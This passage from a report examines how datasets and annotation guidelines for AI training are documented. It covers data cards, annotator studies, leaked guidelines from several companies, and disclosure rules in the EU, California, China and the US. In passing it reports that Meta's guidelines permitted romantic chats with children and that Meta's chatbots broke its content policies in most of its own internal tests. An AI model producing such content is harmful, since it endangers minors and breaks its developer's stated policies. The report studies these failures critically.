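*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) puts more weight on reasons. The Google researchers spent two years working with 12 teams at a large technology company to create 22 cards, and turned the recurring questions into a template that covers 31 aspects of a dataset. The cards summarise annotation methods, among other things, and include explanations that a reader could not work out from the data. Teams adapt the template to their own data, so the cards are hard to fit into a table like the one above. Writing a card made some creators reconsider their work and realise, for example, that their team needed a shared understanding of its labelling terms.

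People who read the cards also wanted to know why information was missing. A company may leave a field empty because the answer is secret or because it doesn't know the answer. Bender and Friedman likewise found that it helps to say when information is unavailable. For the painkiller data, "we did not keep the individual votes" would be an embarrassing but useful entry, because an outsider would know not to ask for them.

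Pushkarna and colleagues intend data cards for readers with access to technical expertise. They recommend other formats for people who use the finished product, who would need a simpler explanation.

### Documenting the work as well as the dataset

In *Documenting Data Production Processes*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied what annotators would want to record. They spent two and a half years working with the companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia, which they call Alamo and Action Data. By late 2021, workers in Syria were doing 90% of Action Data's projects through a partner organisation. The researchers conducted 33 interviews with workers, managers and clients, and held five online workshops where participants discussed the companies' draft documents and designed better ones.

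Alamo originally used documentation mainly to monitor its workers. It recorded errors and individual performance, and put the results on a scoreboard that everyone in the company could see. It later built a wiki with each project's tools, processes and best practices, partly in response to the researchers' feedback. The wiki was supposed to help workers learn, but attention soon shifted to what clients wanted to see in it. Sole, who led a labelling team, wondered, "who am I doing this for?" Action Data's managers wanted written proof of what a client had asked for, in case the client later added requirements or complained about the results.

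A role-play exercise showed how clients' priorities differed from workers'. Three researchers from a Nordic university had hired Action Data to label thermal video from a harbour, so that a safety system could detect people falling into the water. The researchers played annotators and listed the questions they would have. Most were about categories, difficult cases and how precise the labels had to be. The real annotators then added questions the clients had missed, about how much they would earn and whether the data could harm the people in it or the annotators looking at it.

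Workers at both companies also wanted to know who the client was and what product the data would help train. They had good reason to ask. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli recalls meeting Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who labelled satellite images for drones. Participants at both companies favoured a log of every update, with the date, time and name of the person who recorded it. This would help annotators follow the current instructions and help an outsider work out which instructions applied to the painkiller pair.

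Several problems made the documents harder to produce and use. Clients demanded confidentiality, so managers left out details or restricted access. Some Alamo workers did not know they could consult the wikis for other projects. Collecting the information for a document could take weeks because it was scattered across teams. Action Data's templates were in English, which most of the Syrian workers did not speak.

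Alamo's management also influenced the research by repeatedly declining to invite a client to the workshops and turning down a session for workers alone. Workers may have been less frank as a result. The study is good evidence of what workers want to know, but it did not test whether better records would change their labels.

Workers can document some things without a client's permission. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), members of the union ACMU met online weekly for seven months with the organisation PersonalData.IO. They used their own knowledge and experience to map the companies involved in data work. A map like this could help an outsider identify which companies to ask for the guidelines.

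Some people who shape a dataset never label anything. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers built a collection of dishes and food customs from around the world. Community ambassadors won contributors' trust, made it easier for them to take part and explained what mattered to each community. This work affected who contributed and what they offered, but a list of dishes and labels would not record it.

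### How people fill in the forms

Most datasets have far less documentation than any of these proposals would require. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 24,065 datasets that were on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a non-empty dataset card, the platform's version of a datasheet, but those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads.

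Popular datasets also had more complete cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had text in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. But even in the top 100, the section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up only 2.1% of the text.

The platform's template has a section for describing the annotators and the annotation process. Yang and colleagues identified such sections by their headings, so their figures can't show how many cards contain useful information about annotators. The figures are also more than three years old, and the number of datasets was doubling every 18 weeks at the time.

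Research papers have similar gaps. When Bender and Friedman proposed data statements, papers usually described annotators only as "experts" or "crowdworkers". Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* that reporting on annotators' backgrounds was still sparse and inconsistent. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, has encouraged authors to use datasheets or similar forms since it opened a track for datasets in 2021, and it added a formal checklist in 2025. Two others, ICML and ICLR, required neither when Winata and colleagues wrote.

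Companies also struggle with documentation. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, which identified documentation as one of the biggest challenges in building machine learning products. The interviewers concluded that documentation for public datasets was "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data". When Pushkarna and colleagues asked 30 experts at one company for examples of documentation, the experts could quickly name poor ones but could not name any exemplary ones.

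Datasheets are well known among researchers. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes that the papers on datasheets and model cards, a similar form for models, have more than 2,000 citations each. But it cites studies that found such documents inconsistent, incomplete and without a clear purpose or incentive.

### Can a model score the documentation?

Winata and colleagues argue that datasheets are too open-ended to be useful to busy reviewers. Their alternative, DataRubrics, has ten dimensions, including the data's sources, the annotators, the annotation guidelines and quality assurance. For each dimension, a person or a language model chooses from defined labels, explains the choice and cites the relevant part of the paper.

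One criticism of datasheets is that they cover how people created a dataset and what it is useful for, but not annotators, guidelines or quality assurance. This is a little harsh, since the datasheet template includes a question about who collected the data, but it is correct about the guidelines.

Language models can help find such details. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) describes how to extract information from existing documents, including who annotated the data and how they validated the labels. Winata and colleagues go further by having GPT-4.1-mini assess papers from machine learning, language, vision and speech conferences.

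The researchers tested their rubric by having experts apply it to 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS dataset track and having other experts check the work. They then re-annotated 100 data points with the help of GPT-4.1-mini's output and found that 26% of the experts' annotations were still wrong. In many cases, the experts had mistaken human annotations for model-generated ones. The automated scoring made similar mistakes.

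Winata and colleagues conclude that a model could help reviewers make fewer errors. That is plausible, but the test can't show how accurate the model is. If 26% of the experts' labels are wrong, a perfect grader would agree with only 74% of them. A grader that repeated the experts' mistakes would appear to do better. The researchers also used the model's output to decide which labels were wrong, so the check was not independent.

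A more basic limit of automated scoring is that the model is instructed to rely strictly on what the paper says. It can point out that a paper never mentions guidelines, which would save reviewers time, but it can't discover that the developers changed the guidelines in the second week and told nobody. A painkiller dataset with clear guidelines, expert checks and public code could score very well even if a manager had secretly overruled the annotators on every disputed dose.

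### A one-page record of decisions

A record focused on human decisions could be short. Suppose a developer collects 2,000 preference pairs about everyday medicines and asks five annotators to judge each pair. In 120 pairs, one answer gives a dose and the other refers the user to a pharmacist. The invented record below lists the main decisions. "Blank" marks the fields that a standard datasheet would leave empty if the developer answered only the template's questions.

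| Field | Decision | Reason | In a standard datasheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators and pay | 42 contractors at $15 an hour | The supplier's usual rate | Filled in, without the reason |
| Guideline version | Version 1 for 800 pairs and version 2 for 1,200. Version 2 added "a correct dose is not harmful in itself" | Annotators kept asking whether doses were acceptable | Blank |
| Who could override a label | The developer's medical lead, who changed 38 labels. Of these, 30 were in the 120 dose pairs, and all 30 changes favoured the referral | Concern about users with liver disease | Blank |
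| Disputed cases | 460 pairs split three to two. Annotators did not discuss them | To keep the votes independent | Blank |
| Aggregation rule | Majority of five, unless the medical lead overrode it. The developer kept all the votes | The training software accepts one winner per pair | Blank |
| Excluded annotators | Two, whose votes the developer replaced. One judged most pairs in under five seconds, and the other disagreed with the developer on 9 of 20 test pairs | Suspected carelessness | Blank |
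| Contact for objections | The dataset manager | Responsible for corrections | Filled in, without the reason |

A completed CrowdWorkSheet would fill some of the blanks, such as the aggregation rule and the analysis of disputed cases. It would probably still omit the overrides, which are the most revealing entry.

The medical lead changed only 1.9% of all labels (38 of 2,000), but 25% of those on dose pairs (30 of 120). Every change to a dose pair favoured the referral. The second version of the guidelines told annotators that a correct dose was not harmful in itself, so the medical lead was applying a more cautious policy than the one the developer gave its annotators. Someone who objected that the trained model withheld doses would know to question the medical lead's decisions as well as the annotators' votes.

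The entry on excluded annotators also doesn't establish that the second annotator was careless. If all nine of their disagreements on the test pairs were about doses, they may instead have held a different view of acceptable risk. The developer would need to publish the test pairs to settle this.

An outsider with the votes could check parts of the record by counting the three-to-two splits or comparing each majority with the final label. The reasons are harder to verify, since a vote file could not show whether the medical lead was more worried about lawsuits than about liver disease.

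### Boilerplate, extra work and privacy

Forms can encourage boilerplate answers. Winata and colleagues report that authors may give conferences vague or superficial information. Gebru and colleagues found a related problem when they tested their datasheet questions on product teams, who tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were grouped together. The researchers moved these questions into the other sections, reworded questions that could be answered with a yes or no, and replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones.

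Factual questions would help with decision records too. "We took care to resolve disagreements" could describe any dataset, whereas "460 pairs split three to two" is a specific claim that could be shown to be false. The column of reasons is more open to vague answers, because a developer could write "to ensure quality" in every row. The form could also include a field for the alternative the developer rejected. For the aggregation rule, the developer would then have to acknowledge that it could have kept the share of votes and explain why it didn't.

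Another objection is that documentation is work, and the people who do it may get nothing for it. Pablo, a team leader at Alamo, described going "from not documenting at all to documenting everything". Miceli and colleagues warned the company that the burden was falling on its data workers. It could be worse for people who do small tasks online. Díaz and colleagues cite a report that these workers already spend 18 minutes on unpaid work, such as searching for tasks, for every hour of paid work.

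Most of the invented record describes the developer's decisions, which its staff could write up during paid hours. Software could log the votes, dates and guideline versions. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted dataset creators to reflect on their choices, but people would still have to explain their reasons if software logged only the facts.

Collecting reasons from annotators would cost slightly more. If all five annotators spent a minute explaining each of their 2,000 judgments, it would take about 167 hours and cost $2,500 at $15 an hour. Asking only about the 460 disputed pairs would take about 38 hours and cost $575. But the developer can't tell which pairs are disputed until everyone has voted, and by then annotators may have forgotten their reasons and may offer plausible new ones.

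The hardest objection to detailed records is that they can reveal who the annotators are. Díaz and colleagues warn of this risk when developers publish demographic information. Bender and Friedman suggest asking annotators for permission and giving ranges instead of exact values. Replacing names with codes does not always protect annotators. If an annotator has the same code for 250 votes, a colleague who recognises one comment can look up everything else that person wrote. The developer could use new codes for each batch, publish only totals, and let independent reviewers see the full votes in confidence.

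These protections work least well for small groups, whose objections may matter most. In the earlier example of ten votes, all three annotators with liver disease said that an answer giving only the dose was harmful. If the developer published that result, anyone who knew about their illness could tell how each of them had voted. Combining their votes with those of the seven healthy annotators would protect them but hide that everyone at risk had objected. The developer could ask all three for permission to publish the result. If any refused, an independent reviewer could still confirm that annotators at particular risk had objected, without saying how many there were or what illness they had.

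## What do annotation guidelines show when outsiders can read them?

Annotation guidelines are better evidence of what a developer wanted than a datasheet, because they prescribe judgments in advance, while a datasheet describes judgments people have already made. Guidelines also change during a project, because annotators find cases the writers did not foresee. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) describes instructions for labelling street scenes that covered pedestrians sitting on the ground or on a bench. The client later had to add a label for people lying down, because the first version did not cover people sleeping on the street.

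Most guidelines combine several kinds of instruction. An invented set for questions about medicines might contain these entries:

| Part | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | An answer is harmful if it is likely to lead to an injury |
| Ranked priorities | Prefer the more helpful answer unless it could cause harm |
| Example | An answer that gives only the daily maximum for paracetamol is acceptable |
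| Edge case | If the user mentions an illness, the answer must take it into account |
| Escalation | Send the task to a team leader if the user may be considering an overdose |

Two careful annotators could apply the definition and still disagree about whether the answer that gives only the figure is harmful, because they could differ on how likely an injury is. The example settles the question, since an annotator who worries about liver disease will find almost the same answer already marked acceptable, and a reviewer can hold them to that. Annotators will probably treat ibuprofen the same way, even if nobody at the company has considered whether they should. Anyone trying to work out a developer's policy should therefore read the examples at least as closely as the definitions.

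Examples don't cover every case, though. Gonzalo, an annotator in Venezuela, told Miceli and Posada that his instructions for a hate-speech task were full of examples, but that the posts he had to judge were rarely as simple as those examples. He had to interpret the posts himself, knowing that the client would mark his work wrong if it disagreed with him.

### What clients took for granted

Miceli and Posada studied data production as a "dispositif", the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for a network of texts, practices, people and objects that makes one view of the world seem natural. They collected 210 instruction documents from Alamo, the Buenos Aires company described earlier, and from three online platforms that operate in Venezuela. They looked for recurring patterns and unstated assumptions in the documents, then compared them with what people did. They also held 55 interviews with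 workers, managers and clients, observed projects at Alamo, and signed up to the platforms to try the tasks themselves.

The researchers recruited platform workers through online groups and personal contacts and found some of the instructions on the internet, so the sample isn't random. The fieldwork ended in 2021, and most of the tasks concerned images, search results and social media posts. The study is therefore better evidence of what assumptions instructions can contain than of how common each one is today.

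Many instructions assumed an American point of view. The label "foreign language" meant any language except English, although the annotators spoke Spanish. All the examples of a "mail truck" belonged to the US Postal Service. Some definitions of hate speech relied on characteristics that US law protects, which do not include economic class. Miceli and Posada suggest, plausibly, that the clients were trying to reduce their legal risks, but this is an inference from the wording.

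Other assumptions are visible in what a label excludes. One task had the labels "male", "female" and "other", but annotators could use "other" only if the box contained no face because of a software error. This left no label for a person who was neither male nor female. In another task, annotators had to decide whether a post was "building awareness". Praise for a restaurant's karaoke counted, but posts about the writer's own life did not. A third client told annotators not to count an antisemitic image as racist.

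The interviews help explain why these assumptions persisted. Most platform workers could not send comments to the client, and some instructions contained threats. One document opened with "We value your individual opinion" and ended by warning that workers who gave low-quality answers would lose access to the task and not be paid. Low quality usually meant disagreeing with the client. A machine learning engineer in Germany defined noise in the data as "what doesn't fit your guidelines". One worker depended on her platform income to buy insulin, so questioning a definition would have been a serious risk.

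### Guidelines that companies chose to publish

Google employs people to compare search results and judge whether pages are helpful. Its Search Quality Rater Guidelines were once confidential, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reports that they leaked so often that Google decided to publish them.

Publishing the guidelines lets outsiders follow the revisions. Search Engine Land's *Change log* compares the May and September 2019 versions. In the later one, Google put more emphasis on vetting news sources and widened the grounds for giving the lowest rating to content that might spread hate. The document grew from 170 to 181 pages in January 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages*, which also links to earlier versions for comparison.

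Google includes a change log in its guidelines for search quality raters, but the entries are brief. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* quotes one from September 2025 that reads "Updated YMYL definitions". YMYL stands for "Your Money or Your Life", Google's category for subjects that can seriously affect people's health, finances or safety, probably including paracetamol doses. Google called the update minor. Readers can check that by comparing the versions, but they can't learn from the entry why Google changed the definitions or who approved the change.

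Google (2023) states that ratings made under the guidelines help it evaluate its ranking systems but don't directly influence ranking, so someone who objects to a search result can't assume that a line in the guidelines caused it.

OpenAI's researchers published part of their instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations, which usually put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. Annotators could still prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, but not on high-stakes subjects such as medical advice. These rules are precise enough to apply to the painkiller question. An annotator who thought that giving the paracetamol figure was slightly more harmful than referring the user to a pharmacist had to prefer the referral, however unhelpful it was. The researchers acknowledged that the instructions had changed during the project, but readers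 can't examine the training instructions, which put helpfulness first, in the same detail.

### Meta's acceptable answers

In August 2025, Reuters reported on a Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The internal document defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. Global News carried the Reuters account in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document permitted chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and one sample answer it listed as acceptable praised an eight-year-old's body, but it forbade describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the company's chief ethicist.

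Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited content that sexualised children. If he was right, contractors had a general ban and an approved example that contradicted it. In Hendrix (2025), *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, the Reuters reporter stressed that Meta was using the document to train the model. A contractor who saw a similar answer would have had good reason to follow the example.

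Horwitz explained that the standards marked the point below which Meta would step in to adjust the model, so "acceptable" answers were those the company would tolerate, not necessarily those it wanted. Some of these limits depended on wording. For instance, the standards ruled out definitive healthcare advice with phrases such as "I recommend", so an annotator who checked only for such phrases would pass an answer that stated the maximum dose of paracetamol without them.

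Meta removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said the company had not revised other passages Reuters had raised, and Meta declined to share the updated document. The Decoder (2025) reported that another spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, later admitted the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called new restrictions "interim changes".

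The public learned about the contractors' new instructions through another leak, according to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*. The instructions banned romantic roleplay if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one. They also banned giving minors advice about intimacy (TechBriefly, 2025).

Court documents from 2026 show how much a 200-page rulebook can leave out. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports on filings in a case brought by New Mexico's attorney general. According to internal documents in those filings, Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents", CCStartup reported. *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* reports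 that an expert witness at the trial cited Meta's own tests, in which its chatbots broke the company's content policies almost two-thirds of the time. Outsiders could not have learned that failure rate from the rules, even with the right version.

### Two leaks about politics

Business Insider obtained training documents from Elon Musk's company xAI in early 2025 and spoke to seven current and former employees. Its article, reprinted by BusinessGhana as *Inside Grok's war on woke*, describes how annotators worked to make the chatbot Grok the alternative to "woke" rivals that Musk envisioned. Under the documents' guidelines, annotators had to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The sample prompts included whether it is possible to be racist against white people.

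The definition of wokeness in these documents includes being "actively attentive to important societal facts and issues". That sounds like praise, and it becomes a fault only because the instructions tell annotators to watch for it. CBS News adds that Grok was not supposed to impose an opinion that confirmed or denied a user's bias, but was also not supposed to claim that both sides of a debate had merit when they did not. Annotators had to decide whether both sides of a given debate had merit, and that decision matters more than either rule.

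The Apple case is unusual because reporters obtained two versions of the guidelines. In September 2025, Politico compared the version that Apple's contractor TransPerfect used in 2024 with one from March 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. The older version described intolerance as harmful and defined it partly as "a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality", MobileSyrup (2025) reported. The newer version dropped that section and a mention of systemic racism, and marked diversity policies as controversial. Under it, annotators also had to treat questions about Apple's reputation as sensitive, according to Particle News.

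Apple denied that it had changed its approach, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*. AppleInsider also argued that the guidelines had changed but the policy had not, noting that the new text still described discrimination as harmful. But a guideline change can alter the training data whatever the company calls it. If annotators learn that a subject is controversial, they may prefer answers that avoid taking a position. Comparing the two versions shows that the wording changed, but not whether Trump's return was the reason.

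### New leaks in 2026

In September 2026, the technology site 404 Media published a series of articles based on leaked documents for contractors. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how hundreds of people review real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. One guide defines an excellent response as one that shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other material shows contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human. Contractors must escalate conversations that contain personal information or raise possible safety concerns. OpenAI said it filters out personal details before contractors see the conversations, but acknowledged that the filter can miss some.

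Before rating any answers, the contractor summarises what they think the user wants. This summary can determine the rating. One contractor might write that the person with toothache wants a number, and another that the person wants to know whether it is safe to take more tablets. If OpenAI keeps these summaries, an auditor could see which interpretation led to a low score.

Microsoft's instructions for its Copilot chatbot did less to capture annotators' reasons. Contractors saw a user's request, the uploaded photo, and two edited versions, then chose the better edit. Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026) lists the criteria: whether the edit followed the request, whether it preserved the rest of the image, whether it had visible flaws, and how good it was overall. None of the criteria covers whether the person in the photo had agreed to the edit.

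The guidelines told contractors to choose the edit that best fulfilled the request, not to judge whether Copilot should have fulfilled it. This omission mattered because many of the requests were sexual. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors on an internal message board objected to requests to shorten a woman's skirt or enlarge her breasts. One asked who was deciding that Copilot should focus on "basically generating porn". Microsoft replied that it uses customer data as its terms of use describe, which addresses privacy but not the criteria for judging edits.

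The Copilot instructions also told contractors to trust their "gut reaction" and, when in doubt, go with their first impression. The stated reason was that people notice differences in quality that are "hard to articulate". That may well be true of a badly drawn hand, but an annotator's first impression of a photo can also include ideas about how a woman should look. A guideline that discourages reflection makes it harder to separate those ideas from judgments of quality.

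### What the text leaves out

Annotators may settle hard cases in conversation. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, describes Slack channels where people checking contractors' work for OpenAI post an example and ask, "Is this AI?" One contractor said the answer was usually yes. Each reply helps set the standard, but someone who read only the official guidelines would not see these replies.

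Workers also write unofficial guidelines. The Venezuelan platforms provided instructions in English or in faulty translation, so some annotators wrote Spanish guides for each other, with translated definitions and advice on avoiding a ban. A researcher who analysed the labels using only the client's document could be relying on instructions that many annotators had barely read.

Quality scores can enforce a standard that isn't in the guidelines. Miceli and Posada describe three automatic checks on the platforms. The software repeated items to see whether an annotator gave the same answer, compared answers with existing labels, and compared them with other annotators' answers, treating the most common answer as correct. An annotator who had changed their mind after careful thought would fail the first check, and one who honestly disagreed could fail the other two. Workers' guides therefore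 helped people stay close to the majority.

Reviewers may have instructions that annotators can't see. According to Cox, people who checked OpenAI contractors' work had written instructions to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue" when they suspected someone of using AI, and not to explain their suspicions, because that would make AI use easier to hide. Contractors could lose their jobs under this standard. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said it removes experts immediately once it has confirmed AI use. An honest annotator who works quickly and often uses dashes would have trouble defending themselves without knowing why they were suspected.

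No version of the guidelines can show whether annotators followed them. One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, though this is a single account.

Finally, a reader needs to know which version of the guidelines applied to each label. TransPerfect said that Apple's guidelines had gone through more than 70 routine updates in a year, so Politico compared only two of many versions. Unless a developer records the version with each label, even someone who has every version can't tell which one an annotator was following.

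### How much needs to stay secret?

One reason companies keep guidelines confidential is competition, since good guidelines contain lessons that a developer has paid annotators to discover. General principles seem to need less protection. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is in the public domain, so rivals can copy it freely. The detailed examples are more valuable, but they go out of date quickly. At the rate TransPerfect described, a six-month delay in publishing would leave a competitor with a text about 35 updates old. That text would still be useful to an auditor, because labels made under it could still be influencing a model.

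Publishing guidelines could also help people game them. Google publishes its guidelines even though website owners have an incentive to study them. That is encouraging, but Google's ratings don't directly affect ranking, whereas preference labels can directly train a model. The risk also varies within a document. A user can do little with the knowledge that an answer should be "appropriately warm", but a list of clues for detecting AI-written work would help a dishonest annotator. A company could publish the rule against using AI and a way to appeal, while keeping the clues private.

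Safety is a good reason to withhold some passages. A guideline on weapons may need examples of dangerous answers, and a precise description of when a model refuses could help someone get around its refusals. Neither concern would justify withholding a rule about paracetamol warnings. The developer could remove the dangerous examples and mark each removal.

Client confidentiality is a harder problem for a supplier to solve alone. Alamo once needed its workers to photograph their own identity documents and those of relatives for a client's fraud detection system. The company had signed a confidentiality agreement, so a manager had to persuade them that nobody would misuse the documents "without revealing too much of the client's idea". In a case like this, secrecy prevents annotators from making an informed decision about their own data. The contract could protect the client's name and unreleased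 product while allowing the supplier to disclose the instructions after an agreed period.

The strongest evidence for publishing guidelines comes from Meta, which withdrew its rules on romantic conversations with children after one news agency asked about them. Lawyers, policy staff and an ethicist had approved the rules, so outside readers can evidently catch mistakes that a long internal review has missed. Willison (2025), a software developer, understood why Meta kept the document confidential but called such documents some of the best available evidence of how these systems can be expected to behave.

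Publication could also make guidelines less informative. A company that expects hostile headlines may replace a clear example with a phrase like "use good judgment" and settle the real cases in Slack. Political pressure could have a similar effect, since governments can read the guidelines too. Publishing a sample of difficult rulings with the guidelines would make this evasion harder, although the company would still choose the sample.

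A version history would help even if the full text were published late. It should give the old wording, the date and the reason for each change, which is more than Google's brief entries provide. Meta already publishes a change log for its rules on a sensitive subject, child sexual exploitation in users' posts.

Independent reviewers could read the material that remains too sensitive to publish. They would need the messages and scoring rules as well as the guidelines. In the painkiller case, a reviewer could sample disputed answers, find the version of the guidelines in force when the annotators voted, and check whether a manager had given different advice in the chat channel. The reviewer could then report any contradiction without publishing the conversation or naming the annotators.

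## Who can demand these records, and does disclosure lead to oversight?

An independent reviewer can read a developer's chat messages and scoring rules only if the developer agrees or a law requires it to share them. Since 2023, several governments have made rules about how developers document training data. Most of the drafters were thinking of copyright, privacy, product safety or political content, so the people who compare answers and write rubrics appear in these rules mainly in passing.

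### What European law asks developers to record

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

The high-risk rules are more detailed about annotation. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to have suitable practices for "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". The practices must also cover possible biases and the developer's assumptions about what the data measure. For the painkiller data, a developer would have to consider whether "harmful" means advice that is likely to cause an injury or advice that is merely poor.

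The article gives less guidance on disagreement. Data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible", but the text doesn't specify whether two dissenting votes out of five count as errors. It lists "aggregation" as a data-preparation step, which could equally mean merging datasets or counting votes.

Developers of high-risk AI systems must also compile a technical file. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, as adopted in 2024, requires the file to include datasheets with "labelling procedures" where relevant, the reasons for key design choices, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The public doesn't see this file, but Article 74 of the Act lets national regulators inspect it and the training data. Regulators could therefore read the five separate votes if the developer had kept them. Neither Article 10 nor Annex IV explicitly requires developers to keep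 them.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, published in July 2026 according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. A chatbot that answers an occasional question about toothache would usually fall outside the high-risk category anyway, though a medical device built on the same model might not.

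### Three hundred words about data

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Most of the detail is in a code of practice, which the European Commission accepts as a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign the code can record their information on the official *Model Documentation Form*.

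In one item on this form, the developer describes how it obtained and selected its training, testing and validation data, including "methods and resources used to annotate data" and how it generated any synthetic data, all in a recommended 300 words. In another, with a recommended 200 words, it explains how and why it made its key design choices in training. The developer of the painkiller model could mention majority rule there if it considered that a key design choice.

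The form also includes a sample description of training, in which a developer trains its model on "a dataset of human preferences" to align it "with human values". The sample doesn't identify whose preferences these are, so a developer that followed it closely could satisfy the form without answering Coyne's question.

The Act requires more from developers of the most powerful models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of part of the code, refers to Annex XI of the Act for the details. In the institute's copy of that annex, these developers must describe their red-teaming, alignment and fine-tuning in detail where applicable. That could include the choice of testers and the definition of a failure, but the annex lists neither.

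Developers don't send the completed form to anyone by default. The AI Office can request only the items it strictly needs, and must state its legal basis and purpose. It must keep the answers confidential, and the code only encourages signatories to consider publishing any of the form. Signatories keep old versions until ten years after a model's release, which would help a later investigation.

Companies that build products on a model automatically receive some items, but not the item on annotation. A pharmacy that wanted to know why its chatbot withheld doses could request further information if it needed it to understand the model's limitations, and would normally get an answer within 14 days. The code gives the pharmacy's customers no such right. The Open Data Institute argues in *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* that useful disclosure has to cover the parts of development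 that matter most in the real world, many of which concern data practices.

### What the public gets in Europe

The public does get one document, a summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that the summary must cover every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. Preference pairs are therefore in scope, but the developer has to disclose very little about them. It must name a private dataset bought from a third party only if the dataset is already publicly known, and can otherwise describe it in general terms. The Commission also chose to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models", which is where people make most of the judgments this report covers.

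*AIA transparency template blueprint v.2.0* (2024), from the campaign group Open Future, proposed that developers explain their annotation methods and quality checks. Developers who used crowdworkers would also explain how they recruited them and what task they set. The final template instead has three sections, which cover general information, data sources, and processing that affects copyright or illegal content.

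Few developers had filled in even this template by early 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five published summaries as of 12 January, none from a major provider. The AI Office could not yet impose penalties then, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models, so the number may have grown since. The Office can now fine a company that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

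### California, China and Washington

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data online. They must describe "the types of labels used" in any labelled data, and disclose any cleaning, processing or other modification of the data and its purpose. The painkiller developer could write that its labels record which of two answers was preferred. A reader would still not know who made the choice or what instructions they were given.

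China has the most direct rules on annotation. Article 8 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI requires providers to write clear, specific and workable annotation rules, train their annotators and check samples of the labels for accuracy. Article 19 requires them to explain those rules to regulators on request. Provincial guides to registering a public chatbot call for the annotation rules up front, along with a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Under TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, providers should separate annotators from reviewers within a task and have at least one reviewer approve every safety label. A recommended national standard on security in annotation, GB/T 45674, followed in November 2025.

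A Chinese regulator can therefore obtain documents that the EU's AI Office would have to request in outline. But the same measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values", so officials who read the guidelines may be checking that annotators apply the state's values. The public sees neither the guidelines nor the officials' comments.

The US federal government can demand disclosure as a customer. President Trump's Executive Order 14319, of July 2025, bars agencies from buying language models into which developers have intentionally encoded "partisan or ideological judgments", unless users ask for those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the order's disclosure requirement by providing a system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives), specifications, evaluations or similar documents. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies in memorandum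 M-26-04 to obtain at least an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a way for users to report problems. Agencies can also ask for more about training and evaluation. A vendor could meet the minimum without mentioning annotators, although their choices are one of the main ways a political leaning could enter a model.

The table shows who can see five kinds of judgment under these rules. "Nobody" means the rule does not explicitly require anyone to disclose that judgment.

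| Rule | Annotator selection | Guidelines | Aggregation | Rubrics | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
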